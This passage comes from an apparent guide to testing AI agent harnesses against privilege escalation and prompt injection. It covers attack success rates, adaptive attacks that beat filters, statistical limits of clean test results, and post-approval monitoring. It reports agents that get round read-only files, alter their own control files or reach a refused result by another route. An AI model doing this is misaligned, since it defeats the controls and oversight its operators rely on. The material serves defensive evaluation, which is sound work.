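| Poison propagation | Carries untrusted instructions or false claims into memory, configuration or task history that it later treats as trusted | Saved notes, including the source and trust level of each new entry |
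| Self-modification | Changes its own operating rules or lasting preferences in a way that makes later behaviour less safe | Standing instructions, confirmation settings and lists of trusted sources |

Turning off confirmations fits both privilege override and self-modification, so testers should count it once.

A test case must also be valid. AutoRedClaw rejects a case unless it specifies an observable outcome that counts as success. The planted text must be somewhere the agent will look during its task, and the outcome must not already be true when the test starts. For example, if confirmations were off before the run, the test would record an escalation that never happened.

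Some cases test whether outside text can get into the agent's lasting files, while others start with planted text already in those files and test whether the agent acts on it. Across the harnesses, attacks most often got into the file that describes the agent's persona, succeeding in 42.7 per cent of cases. The file of standing instructions did the most harm once altered, with the agent acting on it in 50.9 per cent of cases. The persona file also belongs on the list of control files, even though it may look harmless.

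Testers should report each category of attack separately, because an overall score can hide a weakness. NemoClaw, a harness built for security, let 44.0 per cent of attacks succeed when its files already contained planted text, but the figure for privilege override was 65.0 per cent. In that category it did worse than OpenClaw, which wasn't built for security.

Every AutoRedClaw case includes an attacker, so testers also need to add cases where the agent faces only an ordinary obstacle, such as a read-only file. In Lim and Neo's runs without a written rule, agents got around a read-only file nearly every time.

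### Attempts, escalations and finished work

Four counts are enough for a basic judgement:

- **Attempts:** runs in which the agent proposes a call that would raise its level.
- **Completed escalations:** runs in which a permission, control file or trust label actually changes.
- **Harmless tasks refused:** legitimate tasks that the defence blocks.
- **Tasks finished:** legitimate tasks that the agent completes, compared with the same agent without the defence.

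Suppose 40 of 200 runs contain one attempt each, and one attempt succeeds. The agent escalated in 0.5 per cent of runs, but the harness let through one attempt in 40. If the company switches to a model that tries more often, the second figure is the better guide to how many escalations to expect.

Testers learn nothing about the harness if the agent never attempts a forbidden call. In one set of office tasks run by Narisetty and colleagues, no attack succeeded even without a defence, because the small model read the planted text and carried on with its work. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that standard attacks succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3 per cent of the time, so almost any defence would have looked excellent. Testers can avoid this problem by replacing the model with a script that always proposes the forbidden call. Mellafe Zuvic did this to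 show that LangChain ran a call that ScopeGate refused.

The tests also need actions that the defence should allow. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested permission checkers on 143 actions that the user hadn't authorised and 84 that the user had. A checker that refuses everything would get all 84 wrong. The checkers missed fewer unauthorised actions when given an explicit statement of what the user had authorised, whichever model did the checking. But the statements were always complete, which a real user's may not be, and the test didn't include attackers who adapt.

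### A perfect score with no work done

A defence that stops the agent from doing anything also stops every attack. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something. A defence can therefore do well on AgentDojo by holding the agent to its first plan. All 60 of AgentDyn's tasks require a change of plan, and each includes at least one helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in. These are some of the results with GPT-4o:

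| Defence | Tasks finished without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI, which filters suspicious text | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Progent, which limits tool calls with rules that a model can update | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, which checks departures from an initial plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL has a perfect score against attacks, but it finished no tasks, and any system that does nothing would score the same. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the researchers told the agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, and CaMeL might have finished some tasks with a person's approval. Still, anyone who saw only the attack results in the last column would choose CaMeL. Before looking at those results, a company should decide how many tasks the agent has to finish.

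### Attackers who adapt

Fixed test sets overstate safety because their attacks predate the defence. A filter may recognise the attacks' usual wording, and newer models have probably trained on it. A real attacker can try something else after a failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

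An attacker that revises its attacks even a few times can do much better than a fixed list. AutoDojo has a model revise each attack six times, knowing only how often earlier versions worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this raised the success rate against PIGuard, another text filter, from 0 to 28.0 per cent. The rate was 17.3 per cent when the user had specified the whole task, but 54.2 per cent when the user had left the choice of action to outside content. A test set made up of precise requests would therefore miss much of the risk from requests such as "follow this README".

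PIGuard looks for suspicious text, whereas systems such as CaMeL, FIDES and Progent control what the agent can do. Narisetty and colleagues warned that researchers had mostly tested this second type against fixed attacks too. They compared seven such systems using the systems' published descriptions, but attacked only Progent. Progent was a good target because, although ordinary code checks each tool call, a model can widen the rules after reading tool results. Their adaptive attack targeted that model.

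They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent and ran a sample of AgentDojo tasks three times. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded:

| Tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

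Progent withstood the adaptive attack, which on average did worse than the standard one, probably because wording mild enough to get past the model that sets the rules was also less effective at steering the agent. The attack was a single handwritten template, so this was a much easier test than the one Nasr and colleagues set. Progent also reduced the share of tasks finished under attack from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

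AutoDojo's stronger attacks succeeded against Progent 7.7 per cent of the time with GPT-4o-mini. Together, the two studies suggest that limits on actions are harder to get around than filters on text. Narisetty and colleagues say researchers still need to try optimised attacks and attacks that use only actions the policy already permits.

### No failures in 48 tests

Suppose each trial is independent and has the same probability *p* of failure. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

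*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 48 | 6.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| About 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first three rows match ScopeGate's tests. There were no failures in 48 prepared attempts or in 29 from an attacking model, but the true failure rates could still be as high as about 6 and 10 per cent, respectively. The system wrongly refused none of 10 harmless calls, but it could still wrongly refuse as many as one in four.

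A company should decide what failure rate it can accept before it sees the results. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, gives an example with no errors among 20 components. The upper limit on the error rate was still 13.9 per cent, but the result passed because the researchers had set a tolerance of 20 per cent in advance. That tolerance would be far too high for an agent that could rewrite its own permissions.

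These limits are too low if the trials resemble one another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group of related cases and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 48 trials count as about 25 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 11 per cent. Kaur also counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. ScopeGate's 29 attempts came from a single campaign, so they count as one trial, and one trial without a failure is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95 per cent.

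When an attacker chooses the inputs, the trials no longer represent what the agent will face. An early version of ScopeGate accepted "not a number" as an amount of money. A random sample of ordinary payments might never have included that value, so the measured failure rate could have stayed at zero indefinitely. An attacker who discovered the value could have used it every time. Mellafe Zuvic's tests caught the flaw because they deliberately included strange values.

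Attackers can also keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. The attempts clearly weren't independent, since independent attempts would have given about 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after a hundred. But more attempts still raised the success rate, so a reported rate means little without the number of attempts.

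A structural guarantee, unlike a test result, holds whichever inputs an attacker chooses. For example, a read-only mount rejects every write to the settings file, including writes that no tester thought of. But the guarantee fails if one of its assumptions is false, for instance because the write graph omits a path or the kernel has a flaw. Reviewing the configuration and trying the writes directly would test those assumptions much better than another thousand conversations with the agent.

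### Monitoring after approval

Some attackers may wait until the tests are over. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proved that no finite assessment can rule out an attacker who does nothing until the system passes. Suppose approval allows *H* tasks without further checks, and an active attack raises the chance of a violation in each task from *p* to *v*. Once the system has passed, the attacker can cause an average of

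*H*(*v* − *p*)

extra violations, however strict the earlier test was. In one of Singh's experiments, a monitor that kept running and could withdraw approval reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks, though the agent also carried out fewer tasks.

The company should monitor the files that control an agent's level. Comparing configuration hashes shows that a file has changed. A log should also record what changed, which account made the change and which person approved it, and the agent must not be able to edit that log. Daily hash checks would miss a file that was altered and restored between checks, so it's safer to record every write. The company can test the monitor by making a harmless change without approval and timing how long it takes anyone to notice. It should repeat the structural check and the behavioural tests whenever it changes the model, the harness or the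 agent's role, or adds another agent.

Several signs suggest that a defence is failing:

- **A settings file has changed and the log names no person who approved it.** Treat this as an escalation until someone explains it, even if the new setting looks sensible.
- **Reviewers never refuse anything.** Every request may have been harmless, so send them a staged one that they ought to reject. If they approve it, the prompts aren't protecting much.
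- **Blocked attempts drop to zero after an update.** The new model may behave better, or its calls may no longer go through the check. A scripted forbidden call will show which.
- **Nearly everything has the untrusted label.** Label creep has set in, and users will probably start approving whatever the harness asks about.
- **The list of exceptions only grows.** If nobody can say why an old exception exists, remove it and see what stops working.
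- **The agent gets what it wanted by another route soon after a refusal.** The write graph is missing a path, and the agent has just found it.
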